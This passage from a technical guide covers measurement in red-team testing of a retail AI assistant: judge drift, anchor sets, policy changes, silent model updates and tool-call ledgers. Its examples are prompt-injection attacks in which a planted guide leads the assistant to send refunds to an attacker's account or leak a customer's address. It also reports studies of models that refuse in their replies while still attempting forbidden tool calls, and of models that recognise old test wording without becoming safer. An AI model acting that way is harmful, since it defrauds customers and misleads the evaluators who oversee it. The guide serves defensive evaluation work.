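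Wan and colleagues found that judges can give very different attack success rates for the same outputs, so changing the judge alone can change the rate. *MUSE* (2026), which describes a safety-testing platform, compared two candidate judges using the same prompt and the same 190 conversation turns from simulated attacks. GPT-4o labelled 12.1% of the turns as compliance with the attacker, and GPT-5.2 labelled 4.7%. On all 14 turns where they disagreed about compliance, GPT-4o found compliance and GPT-5.2 did not.

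### A fixed judge and new outputs

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, call it "judge drift" when a fixed judge agrees less with people because the stream of outputs has changed. They tested this on German and English e-commerce conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Each test stream had 500 conversation turns, and the mix of ratings changed abruptly after turn 214. Their software retuned the judge's prompt at set points, using the human ratings so far, but it did not retune between turns 163 and 265. The same prompt therefore handled the 51 turns before the change and the 51 after it.

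For one tuning method with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, the average error rose from 0.37 points before the change to 0.66 after it, then fell to 0.52 by the end of the stream after more tuning. The published percentages imply that the error with the original, untuned prompt fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6 across the same change. Tuning had probably fitted the judge to the earlier conversations, though Kleinkop and colleagues say their experiments do not establish the cause. They used one benchmark and three repeats per condition, and the software received a perfect human rating immediately after each turn, which no real programme could arrange.

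Two other studies found similar losses. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on older models' answers to mathematics and knowledge questions. Most judges struggled with answers from newer, stronger models, but training on newer answers helped. Piet (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, collected ten months of real user interactions and found that jailbreak detectors trained at one point in time performed poorly against newer attacks.

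An anchor set is a fixed set of past outputs with human labels. Rerunning the judge on it can reveal a change in the judge, but not a change in the outputs the judge now receives. Suppose a new model's longer refusals cause the retailer's judge to wrongly flag 15% of harmless outputs instead of 5%. If the true success rate stays at 8.2%, the reported rate will rise from 12% to 21%. The anchor set won't reveal the extra errors because its outputs all come from the old model, and the judge will label them as it did before.

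People have to label new outputs to detect a change in the judge. Suppose reviewers label 110 random outputs from recent nights and find 100 harmless, of which the judge had flagged 15. The Wilson interval for its false-alarm rate is 9% to 23%. On the older calibration set, it flagged 10 of 200 harmless outputs, an interval of 3% to 9%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A fall in sensitivity takes longer to detect because the 110 outputs contain only about ten violations.

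| Judge's labels on the anchors | Agreement with people on new outputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | A shift in the success rate comes from the target, the policy or the attacks |
| Changed | Changed | Someone changed the judge |
| Unchanged | Worse | The judge is meeting outputs it handles badly, or the reviewers have changed how they label |
| Changed | Unchanged | The judge changed, mainly on kinds of output that are now rare |

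The team can check the reviewers by adding a few anchors to their queue without marking them as anchors. If the reviewers now label those anchors differently from before, their standard has changed and the judge may be fine.

### Before a planned upgrade

Before replacing the judge, the team should score every anchor with both the old and new versions, changing nothing else. If the prompt also needs rewriting, the team should test that change in a separate comparison.

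Suppose the retailer has 200 anchors, of which 100 are violations and 100 are not:

| | New judge: success | New judge: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge: success | 92 | 3 |
| Old judge: failure | 14 | 91 |

The two versions agree on 183 of the 200 anchors (91.5%), but 14 of the other 17 labels flipped to success and only 3 flipped to failure. The success rate on the anchors therefore rose by 11 out of 200, or 5.5 percentage points.

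The exact McNemar test shows whether chance could explain such a lopsided result. It ignores the 183 anchors with matching labels. If the versions were equally ready to report a success, each of the 17 flips would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 3, in either direction, is

p = 2 × [C(17,0) + C(17,1) + C(17,2) + C(17,3)] ÷ 2¹⁷ = 2 × 834 ÷ 131,072 = 0.013

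The shift is therefore probably real, with an approximate 95% interval of 1.5 to 9.5 points. If 9 flips had gone one way and 8 the other, agreement would still have been 91.5%, but the shift would have been half a point, with a p-value of 1.

The test doesn't show which version of the judge is right, so the next step is to compare the flips with the human labels. Suppose 4 of the 14 new successes are violations that the old judge missed, and the other 10 are false alarms. Of the 3 flips to failure, 2 correct false alarms and 1 is a missed violation. The new judge then catches 3 more of every 100 violations but wrongly flags 8 more of every 100 harmless outputs. Harmless outputs are far more common in the nightly slice than among the anchors, so the reported rate there would rise from 12% to almost 20%. Subtracting the 5.5 points measured on the anchors would correct the chart by too little.

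Some labels would flip even without an upgrade, because a judge model can give different answers to the same input. The team should therefore run the old judge on the anchors twice. If those two runs differ on 4 anchors, but the old and new judges differ on 17, the upgrade caused some of the flips, even if flips in opposite directions cancel out.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) propose an audit of about 200 judge calls that specifies an action for each kind of change. Their judges give graded scores.

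| What changed | How to recognise it | Action |
|---|---|---|
| All scores moved up or down | The new version puts outputs in nearly the same order, but over 10% cross the pass mark | Recalibrate on the anchors |
| Outputs changed order | The versions' rankings differ by more than either version's rankings on two runs | Rescore past outputs, or keep the old judge |
| Scores stopped separating good from bad | Over half the outputs get one score, or clean and flawed anchors score nearly alike | Don't use the new judge |

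Their worst case was switching the judge from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 when scoring machine-learning research proposals. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a specific assessment of each one, so someone reading a few of its explanations wouldn't have noticed the problem. The change in the average score looked like ordinary leniency. The limit of one half applies only to graded scores, since most labels from a success-or-failure judge are failures anyway.

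The change measured on anchors can also be larger or smaller than the change on other outputs. In Zhang and Yang's test, Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but only 0.11 on the wider pool of proposals. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the shift was smaller on the anchors (0.45) than on the pool (0.73). The retailer can guard against this by running both versions of the judge on a few hundred recent stored outputs, which requires no new human labels.

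Changing the judge can shift its scores without making it less accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) used 18 exact McNemar tests to compare neighbouring sizes of one judge model and successive releases of another on three datasets. After Holm's correction, only two tests found a significant difference in accuracy, both between the smallest judge and the next size up. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found that all five version changes in a study of essay marking shifted the average score, by 19 to 133 points out of 1,000. Two made the judge more lenient and three made it stricter. The results are compatible because the first paper measured how often a judge picked the better of two answers, and a judge can become stricter without getting worse at that. Sunkavalli's result is more relevant here because an attack success rate depends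 on how strict the judge is.

The team must also log verdicts that the harness couldn't read. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the software replaced unreadable verdicts with a default answer and kept no record of doing so, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of a large change was real. If the retailer's harness counts unreadable verdicts as failed attacks, a new judge that formats its answers differently will make the assistant look safer.

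Once the new judge is in use, its results shouldn't continue the old line on the chart without an adjustment. Sunkavalli calculated that one version change would make a group of students appear to decline by 133 points even though their essays hadn't changed. Calibrating each version on 100 essays with human scores removed the false decline on average, leaving an error of up to about 13 points in 95% of cases. The retailer can also rescore several weeks of stored outputs with the new judge, so that the chart shows both lines for that period.

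### Unannounced changes and daily tests

A hosted judge can change without the team touching it. Some of the model names in Sunkavalli's study were aliases that the vendor could point at a different model. As a precaution, Sunkavalli had every judge score the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection. One judge failed on all 12 because its provider had withdrawn access partway through. Pinning the exact model version reduces this risk, and a team can nearly remove it by running an open model itself.

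The team can check for changes in the judge by rescoring some anchors every night and raising an alarm if the result differs from the starting result at the 5% level, but false alarms build up over many nights, as they do across many slices. If the judge never changes and the nightly tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 nights is 79%, and the team would expect about 18 over a year. Pooling each night's results with the earlier ones slows this build-up, but with enough nights a false alarm becomes almost certain. The team could use a stricter level of 5% ÷ 30 for a 30-night period, but the test would then miss smaller changes and have to start again on the 31st night.

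An anytime-valid test avoids this problem. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) defines it as a test whose chance of a false alarm stays within the chosen limit no matter when someone decides to stop. One way to build such a test is to treat the evidence as a gambler's pot that starts at 1, with each rescored anchor a bet that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the pot doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality (1939), the pot then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so an alarm at 20 keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, however many nights the test runs. For a false-alarm limit of α, the alarm level is 1/α, as in *CELEUS* (2026).

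### How "Who Drifted" separates the judge from the product

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses this kind of test to help engineers work out whether a quality score fell because the product got worse or because the judge changed. People label a set of anchor items before monitoring starts. Li's main setup has 200 anchors, and the current judge rescores one of them at random after every fifth item from the product.

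The next step is to calculate the gap between the judge and the human label, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

g = (judge's score − human label + 1) ÷ 2

A value of 0.5 means that they agree. The average gap for the original judge over all the anchors is the baseline, q. Each rescored anchor then multiplies the pot by

1 + λ × (g − q)

where λ is the size of the bet. The method can set λ from earlier anchors but not from the current one. This pot grows when the judge's scores rise relative to the human labels. Another pot, with the sign reversed, grows when they fall.

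The old judge in the upgrade example misses 10 of the 100 violations and wrongly flags 5 of the 100 other anchors, so q is 0.4875. With λ = 1, a false alarm multiplies the first pot by 1.51, a missed violation by 0.51, and a correct label by 1.01. At the old judge's error rates, the average multiplier is exactly 1. If the vendor silently installed the new judge, the average would rise to almost 1.03, because false alarms would go from 5 to 13 and missed violations from 10 to 7.

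The alarm level has to allow for every pot, so it is the number of pots divided by the limit. With two pots and a 5% limit, it is 2 ÷ 0.05, or 40. Li's answers each have five ratings, which makes ten pots, so with a 10% limit the level is 100. The retailer's pot would typically need about 250 rescored anchors to reach 40. With one anchor for every five attempts, the retailer's nightly English run of 2,000 attempts would include 400 anchors, so the alarm would usually go off within two nights.

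A separate alarm monitors the product's scores. A worse product cannot affect the anchor scores, but a changed judge can affect both sets of scores. Because a changed judge may set off the product alarm first, Li adds a guard window, which is a number of items to wait after a product alarm. The verdict is "judge" if the anchor alarm goes off before the product alarm or within the window, "system" if only the product alarm has gone off by the end of the window, and "none" if neither alarm goes off.

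Li tested the method on ratings of assistant answers and of summaries, with 60 simulated runs of 1,200 items for each condition. In one test, a newer and more lenient Gemini model silently replaced the judge after item 300. In another, the same model received a stricter scoring prompt.

| Result | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Version changes detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter-prompt runs attributed to the judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
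| False alarms when nothing changed, Li's method | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms when nothing changed, rolling z-test | 75% | 67% |

The rolling z-test, which Li describes as standard industry practice, compares recent anchors with the baseline at the 5% level after every new score. It often raised alarms sooner than Li's method, but on the assistant answers 16 of its 60 alarms came before the judge had changed. The stricter-prompt results are for a guard window of 300 items. With a window of 50, Li's method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of the 120 runs on assistant answers, compared with 10 with the 300-item window. The paper's text gives 240 out of 240 for the summaries, but its table covers 120 runs.

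The method failed when Li used only 50 anchors, rescored after every 20th item, with a judge whose scores had dropped by 0.25. The anchor alarm took about 420 items instead of 120, and the product alarm usually went off long before it. The verdict was "system" in 48 of 60 runs on assistant answers and 58 of 60 on summaries, although only the judge had changed. A small anchor set can therefore be worse than none if people trust the verdict. The same setup detected the version change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

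In the single-author preprint *Who Drifted*, Li tested the method on the quality of answers and summaries, not on attacks. The experiments cover only two real judge changes. Half of the 120 stricter-prompt runs also contained a real decline in the product, and Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict for those runs, so a team that gets this verdict still has to check the product with a judge it trusts.

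A red team would need to make two changes. Li's product alarm responds only to falling quality, but a red team should watch for movement in both directions, because a judge that starts missing successful attacks can make it look as if the vulnerability has been fixed. The false-alarm guarantee also assumes that an unchanged judge would, on average, repeat its original scores. If the judge's answers vary between runs, a baseline from a single pass will be slightly wrong, and the pot may eventually grow even if the judge hasn't changed. Scoring each anchor several times at the start reduces this error.

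The betting approach also works with the fresh human labels that the team needs to detect changes in the stream. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), automated judges label every output, and a random rule sends some outputs to people within a long-run labelling budget. The interval for the true rate is valid whenever the analyst checks it.

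### Building and protecting the anchor set

The right number of anchors depends on the smallest change that matters. With success-or-failure labels, at least six must flip to reach the 5% level, even if all flip in the same direction, because five such flips have a p-value of 0.06. In a set of 50 anchors, six flips would be a shift of 12 percentage points. Graded scores need fewer anchors, which is one reason to include the judge's raw score in the attempt record. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, while the smallest change needed about 100. Zhang and Yang put the minimum at about 24 anchors chosen from different categories.

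The retailer's 200 anchors should come from real runs and include every slice, with both violations and harmless outputs. Verdicts on clear refusals rarely flip, so the set also needs borderline cases and outputs that earlier judges got wrong. Li's test pools all the anchors, so it is weak at detecting a change confined to one slice. If 20 of the retailer's anchors are in Spanish and the new judge flips 4 of those to success but changes no other verdicts, the overall shift is only 2 points. The report should therefore also list flips by slice. Each anchor must contain everything the judge normally sees, including tool calls, or the test will measure the judge on a different task.

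Anchors go out of date as the target and the attacks change. The team can replace a quarter of them every three months with recently labelled outputs, and score the old and new sets with the same judge on the same night so that later results can be compared with earlier ones. It shouldn't replace the judge and the anchors together, because that comparison would no longer be possible. Each new set needs a new baseline and a pot that starts again at 1, and each restart brings another 5% chance of a false alarm. The next section covers policy changes, which may require new human labels for the existing anchors.

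The set also loses its value if anyone uses it to improve the judge. Li keeps the anchors out of all other calibration. Automatic prompt tuning needs care here, because several of the methods that Kleinkop and colleagues tested copy past examples and their human ratings into the judge's prompt. A judge with the anchors in its prompt would do well on them however badly it rated other examples. The team should store the anchors apart from the data for tuning prompts and thresholds, limit who can read or edit them, and record a checksum so that an accidental edit isn't mistaken for a change in the judge. If the judge is a hosted model, its provider receives the anchors each time the team rescores them, so the contract should forbid training on them.

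## Separating changes in the target, the policy and the attack data

Suppose the attack success rate on the retailer's hidden-instruction slice has stayed near 12% for weeks and then rises to 18%, or 72 successes in 400 attempts. On the same 40 goals, a six-point rise is more than three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The assistant may have become easier to attack, but a stricter policy, better attacks or a judge that reports more successes would produce the same rise.

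The team can check the possible causes in this order:

| Check | What to compare |
|---|---|
| 1. Version log | The version fields in the attempt records of the two runs |
| 2. Test mix | The goals, attacks, attempts per goal and share of attacks that reached the assistant |
| 3. Policy | Human labels for the same outputs under the old and new rules |
| 4. Judge | The old and new judges' labels for the same stored outputs |
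| 5. Target | Old and new outputs, labelled by the same judge |

The early checks take minutes, and the later ones depend on them. Assessing whether a judge is right requires knowing which policy applies, and measuring the target requires knowing what the judge did.

In this example, the log shows only one difference between the two runs, a new judge version. The judge is therefore the most likely cause, but other causes are still possible because some changes aren't logged. A vendor can alter a model without renaming it, and a colleague can edit the policy document without changing its version number.

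A different mix of goals and attacks can move a pooled rate by itself, so the simplest check is to recalculate both rates on only the goals and attacks that the two runs share. A change in how often attacks reach the assistant can also move the rate if the harness wrongly counts undelivered attacks as failures. Suppose the assistant follows the planted guide in 20% of the attempts in which it sees it. If the search tool returned the guide in 60% of attempts before and 90% now, the rate would rise from 12% to 18%, although the assistant is no more likely to follow the guide when it sees it.

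The baseline run without attacks is a useful control. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that the systems it tested gave unsafe responses to 11.08% of plain requests and 18.65% under attack. If the retailer's success rate with clean documents rises along with the rate under attack, the cause is more likely to be a change that affects every output, such as a new judge, than a new weakness to planted documents.

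### Attacks that improve and attacks that go stale

When a language model writes the attacks, the attack data can change without anyone editing it. A stronger attacking model will find better wordings, and the attack success rate will rise even if the assistant hasn't changed.

A stored library has the opposite problem. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, gives three reasons fixed tests lose value: developers repair the weaknesses the tests cover, the test data leaks into training, and attackers move on to new methods. Repairs and leaks both lower the rate, but a leak may teach the model to recognise the test without making the model safer.

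*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* predicts that developers may increasingly configure systems to refuse prompts that resemble known jailbreaks, so the benchmark may separately test whether a system refuses because of the attack's form or the harmful request inside it. The retailer can do this for chat attacks by putting an ordinary refund question inside the role-play text of an old attack. If the assistant refuses, it is reacting to the role-play. For planted documents, the team can reword the false staff notice and keep the same goal. If the old wording succeeds 4% of the time and the new wording 12%, the assistant or one of its filters has probably learned to recognise the old wording, and the weakness is still there.

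Because of problems like these, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argued in *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* that people generally should not compare attack success rates across time, settings or systems. If June's attacks are new, the June and March rates estimate different quantities (different "estimands", in the terms of their later paper).

The later paper still accepts comparisons that meet its two conditions, which a team can arrange by running two suites. The fixed suite keeps the same goals, attack texts, number of attempts and success rule, so changes in its success rate reflect the target or the judge. It measures resistance only to those attacks, which is enough to track a trend. The fresh suite uses new attacks each time. It helps the team discover weaknesses and shows what current attacks can do, but a change in its success rate could come from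 the target, the attacks or both.

The team should never join the two lines. Suppose the fixed suite's rate falls from 12% in March to 6% in May and 4% in June, while the fresh suite's rate rises from 13% in March to 15% in June. If the team retired the fixed suite in June and continued its line with the fresh one, the chart would jump from 6% to 15% and look like a serious regression. Rescaling wouldn't solve this, because no single factor converts one rate into the other. The fresh rate is about 1.1 times the fixed rate in March and almost four times in June.

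If the March build still runs, the team can learn more by trying June's fresh attacks on both builds. Suppose they succeed 20% of the time against the March build and 15% against the June build. The success rate has then fallen by a quarter on new attacks, compared with two thirds on the fixed suite, so much of the apparent progress applies only to the old attacks. This comparison is fair only if nobody tuned the new attacks on just one of the builds, because that would make that build look weaker.

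A fixed suite eventually needs replacing. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) proposes a way to replace it with little human effort. Software turns the output of attack generators into a set of prompts that every model receives, and developers rerun the process when new models and attacks appear. The retailer could freeze a selection of its fresh attacks every few months, run the old and new fixed suites side by side for a few weeks, and then start a new line on the chart for the new suite.

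### When the policy changes

A new rule can change the correct label for an unchanged output. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, built a test set of 50,000 posts from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, all about hostility between men and women. A policy change gave 10,000 of the posts a different label. They built the set to test how well moderation software adapts to new rules, so an ordinary revision may affect a much smaller share of posts.

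To measure the effect of a policy change, the same reviewers label a common sample of stored outputs under both versions. Suppose the retailer now allows refunds as store credit, which it used to forbid, and also forbids the assistant to repeat a bank account number in a reply. Reviewers label 200 random outputs from the slice:

| | New policy: violation | New policy: no violation |
|---|---|---|
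| Old policy: violation | 14 | 3 |
| Old policy: no violation | 11 | 172 |

The violation rate rises from 17 in 200 (8.5%) to 25 in 200 (12.5%) with no change in the assistant. The approximate 95% interval for this four-point rise is 0.4 to 7.6 points, so the team might decide to label all 400 outputs. The net increase of 8 violations also understates how many labels changed, which was 14.

The report should end the old line on the day the new policy takes effect and start a new one, with both figures for the common sample beside the gap. The team can extend the new line backwards by relabelling older outputs, but only for rules that the old attacks happened to test. No attack in the library was designed to make the assistant repeat an account number, so the 11 new violations are accidental, and a deliberate attack might succeed much more often. The team therefore needs to add attack goals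 for the new rule.

The anchors also need new labels. Otherwise, a judge that correctly applies the new policy will disagree with the old labels, and the anchor test will wrongly show that the judge has drifted. The team should keep both sets of labels, each with its policy version. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ties every label to a policy version that nobody can edit afterwards.

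Pinterest also compares its reviewers' labels with those of policy specialists. If the reviewers agree with one another but not with the specialists, they probably share a misunderstanding. After a policy change, a likely reason is that they are all still applying the old rule.

Relabelling is easier if the records separate what happened from whether it was allowed. In Lu and colleagues' system, a model describes each post in a fixed format that doesn't depend on the policy. The software then finds similar past cases and decides the result by a vote of their current labels. When the policy changes, people update the labels on the past cases without changing the models. For tool calls, the retailer can more simply record "refund sent as store credit" as a fact and use a short table of rules to decide whether it is a violation.

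### Dividing the rise between the judge and the target

In the example, the attacks and the policy are the same in both runs, so the judge and the target remain to be checked. The harness stored every output, so the team can use crossed rescoring, in which both judges label both sets of outputs. The new judge here is not the candidate judge from the previous section.

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
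| Old outputs | 12% (48 of 400) | 15% (60 of 400) |
| New outputs | 14% (56 of 400) | 18% (72 of 400) |

There are two ways to get from 12% to 18%. Changing the judge first adds 3 points (12% to 15%), and changing the outputs then adds another 3 (15% to 18%). Changing the outputs first adds 2 points (12% to 14%), and changing the judge then adds 4 (14% to 18%). The judge therefore accounts for 3 or 4 points and the target for 3 or 2, depending on the order. The averages are

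judge: (3 + 4) ÷ 2 = 3.5 points

target: (2 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2.5 points

These averages add up to the full six points, which makes them convenient for a report. A third change, such as a new policy, would mean scoring eight combinations and averaging over six orders. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value.

The average is a convention for dividing the one point that appears only when both the judge and the outputs are new. It doesn't predict the effect of undoing only one change. Going back to the old judge today would lower the rate by 4 points, to 14%, and restoring the old assistant under the new judge would lower it by 3, to 15%. A team deciding whether to roll back the assistant should use those cells instead of the average.

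The target's effect is also less certain than the judge's. Both judges label the same 400 outputs, so counting the flipped labels measures the judge's effect. The target's effect compares two different sets of random outputs, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. Its 2.5 points could therefore be anything from about −1 to 6, so the target may not have changed at all, and the six-point rise looked convincing mainly because of the new judge.

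If the vendor has changed the model, the team can't make more attempts on the old one, but it can use the outputs from earlier nights. If both judges labelled the outputs from ten nights before the rise and ten nights after it, the standard error would fall to about half a point.

Crossed rescoring doesn't show which judge is right, and a judge can make different kinds of errors on two targets even if its overall accuracy is the same on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured success rate is 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge wrongly flags more safe responses from the first and misses more violations from the second. They also cite an earlier study in which two judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as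 harmful, an error that was rare with other models. Part of the 2.5 points attributed to the target may therefore be judge error, and only human labels on the new outputs can show whether it is.

The method also assumes that both runs used the same attacks. An adaptive attacker writes each message in response to the assistant's last reply, so a changed assistant will receive different attacks. The team can keep the attacking model and its budget the same, but the target's share will still include the attacker's reaction to the change.

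### Which part of the target changed

If the target's share survives the extra nights of data, the next task is to find the part responsible.

| Part | How it can change without a release | How to check it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor updates it or serves it on different hardware | Send fixed probes directly to the vendor's API |
| System prompt | Someone edits a template or a value inserted into it | Compare the full prompt that the harness recorded |
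| Filters | The vendor changes a threshold | Send stored attacks through the filter alone |
| Retrieval | New documents push the planted guide up or down the results | Compare its rank in the two runs |
| Tools | Another team changes a permission or a validation rule | Repeat stored tool calls in the test environment |

For the parts it controls, the team can restore one old version at a time and rerun the attacks. If the old system prompt brings the rate back to its earlier level and the old filter settings don't, the prompt is the likely cause.

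Prompt changes can reach users without normal review. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt for the chatbot Grok reached users on the social network X. The company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Each slice of the data should be analysed separately. In one of Li's simulations, quality fell on only one topic. A single monitor for all topics never detected the fall, even when the stronger judge checked 30% of the items, but separate monitors for each topic detected it with the same number of checks.

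The slice of ordinary refund questions also helps here, because it shows whether a new model refuses more of everything. It is hard to predict whether an update will make a model refuse more or less often. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared versions of models that handle text and images, and found that newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused slightly more often. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which tests models with more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages, also found that refusals varied over time. It warns that models increasingly decline without saying so, and a count of refusal phrases would miss this.

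### Detecting an unannounced model change

The model is the hardest part to check because the vendor controls it. Running a large benchmark every day would reveal some changes but is expensive. Two cheaper methods need only the first token (a word or part of a word) of each response.

Chauvin and colleagues use log probabilities, which some APIs return along with the text. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the API can report the logarithms of the highest ones. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests because servers process requests in groups and on different hardware, so testing for equality would raise constant false alarms.

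Their method, logprob tracking, sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and repeats this to collect a set of responses from before and after a possible change. For each token i it averages the log probability in the two sets, and then calculates

S = average over tokens of |mean before − mean after|

To test whether S is larger than chance would produce, a program shuffles the responses between the two sets many times and counts how often the shuffled sets differ by at least as much. In experiments on small open models, this test could detect a single step of additional training.

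The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's responses with the next day's and flagged only changes that were large and far outside the endpoint's usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them affecting models with publicly available weights. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change. No provider confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes. Of the four providers the researchers contacted, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly.

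Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, which detects model changes from the output text alone. At a temperature of zero, a model picks its most probable token, so it normally gives the same answer every time. On a few inputs, however, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny variations on the server determine which one the model returns. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, so that it returns the same token every time.

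B3IT finds these inputs by sending many short prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. It samples five of them 50 times each as a reference, then three times each at every check. If each input has two equally likely answers, its three samples will match by chance 25% of the time. This will happen for all five inputs in only about one in 1,000 checks, so it is good evidence of a change.

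| | Logprob tracking | B3IT |
|---|---|---|
| What it observes | Probabilities of the likeliest first tokens | The first token, on inputs with a near tie |
| Cost of hourly checks for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices | $0.14 | $2.20 |
| Endpoints where it works | 23% of 710 | 73% to 78% of 131 |
| Changes found | 37 on 189 endpoints in over four months | 8 endpoints out of 53 in 23 days |
| What it misses | Changes that affect only later tokens; APIs that hide probabilities | Changes that affect only later tokens; models with no near ties or with hidden reasoning |

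One of the eight changes that B3IT found matches a public changelog. Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion. The 131 endpoints in the coverage test were all cheap, so coverage could be different for the expensive models that many products use. A provider could also recognise such probes and answer them from a stored copy.

A company that buys its model through a reseller can compare it with the original. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask both endpoints to pick a letter, number or colour from a list, because each model picks some options more often than others. An audit takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. For some models, a small change to the system prompt or settings can also trigger an alarm, so the retailer should send these probes directly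 to the vendor, without its own system prompt.

None of these methods shows whether safety has changed. Logprob tracking cannot distinguish a new model from new server software, and an extra training step on ordinary conversations might have no effect on refund attacks. An alarm is a reason to run the fixed suite at once, with enough attempts to detect a change that matters. At the average rates in the two field studies, an unrelated change has about a 2% to 5% chance of falling in any given week, so an alarm in the same week as a rise in attack success is probably not a coincidence. The timing is weaker evidence when the provider updates its models often.

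The absence of an alarm doesn't rule out a change on the vendor's side either. Chauvin and colleagues recount that infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 degraded some of Claude's responses for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to one model. Such a fault would affect only two or three of the 15 requests in a B3IT check, which might not be enough to raise an alarm. But if attacks succeeded on half of the affected requests and 12% of the others, the slice's overall attack success rate would be 18%.

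## Counting outbound traffic and simulated actions in agent tests

An assistant's replies don't always match its actions, so tests of a target with tools need records of both.

*Mind the GAP* (2026) found 219 cases in which a model refused in its reply but still attempted the forbidden tool call, even though the system prompt stressed safety. Among replies that were safe as text, the share with a forbidden call ranged from 1.0% for Claude with such a prompt to 79.3% for GPT-5.2 with a prompt that encouraged tool use. The prompts differ, so these two figures can't be used to rank the models.

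*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) separates attempted violations from completed ones. Models received the same prompts with and without tools, in 1,500 generated financial scenarios. One version of the environment blocked unsafe transactions and another let them through. Attempts far outnumbered completed violations, so a team that counts only completed refunds may not notice how much it relies on the refund tool's own checks.

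### The mock-effect ledger

A mock-effect ledger has one line for each call to a simulated tool. Each line lists the tool, its arguments, any marked test data the call touched, the tool's output, and how severe the effect would have been if the tool were real.

| Tool | Arguments | Marked test data | Reply | Severity if real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | "returns policy" | Planted guide | Guide returned | None |
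| Refund | Order 1182, $64, account ending 0931 | Attacker's account number | Accepted | High |
| Email | Outside address, order summary | Home address of test customer 17 | Accepted | High |
| Refund | Order 1183, $20, account ending 0931 | Attacker's account number | Rejected | Low |

Marked test data are invented values that appear in only one place, such as an account number used in a single planted guide. If the number turns up in a refund call, it must have come from that guide. The harness can find it with a text search that ignores spacing and punctuation.

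The team should write down the severity rules before the run, so that identical refunds get the same rating. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, which proposes a severity scale for agents' actions, criticises earlier benchmarks for reporting only whether an attack succeeded. A yes-or-no result does not distinguish between a blocked attempt, an irreversible deletion and a leak.

A tool call's arguments may not show its full effect, because one call can change several orders. The simulated tools in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) return a snapshot of the environment's state after each call, and risky tools also set a flag. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) determines each outcome from the final state, the tool calls and the agent's replies together. It doesn't count an attack as successful just because the malicious text reached the agent.

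### Combining the ledger with the judge

Suppose the judge reads only the messages in the retailer's 400 attempts, and a simple rule marks the ledger lines that the policy forbids.

| | Ledger: forbidden action | Ledger: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text judge: success | 20 | 28 | 48 |
| Text judge: failure | 3 | 349 | 352 |
| Total | 23 | 377 | 400 |

Human reviewers then check the 28 attempts that only the judge marked. Ten are real violations, in which the assistant disclosed private information in its reply or agreed to a forbidden refund without calling the tool. The other 18 are judge errors. If the reviewers also confirm all 23 ledger entries, there are 23 + 10 = 33 true violations, or 8.25% of attempts.

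The judge alone would have given 12%, and the ledger alone 5.75%. The judge missed only three violations, but they were silent actions, which staff reading the conversations would probably miss too.

The success rule determines whether an empty promise counts. If the rule counts only forbidden tool calls, the total is 23. To avoid confusion, the report can show that the assistant acted in 23 attempts and disclosed information or agreed without acting in another 10.

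The total of 33 is a minimum because nobody reviewed the other 349 attempts. If the assistant leaked an address in a reply and the judge missed it, the ledger would not record it either. Reviewing a random sample of those attempts, with the correction for judge errors described earlier, gives an estimate of what both methods missed.

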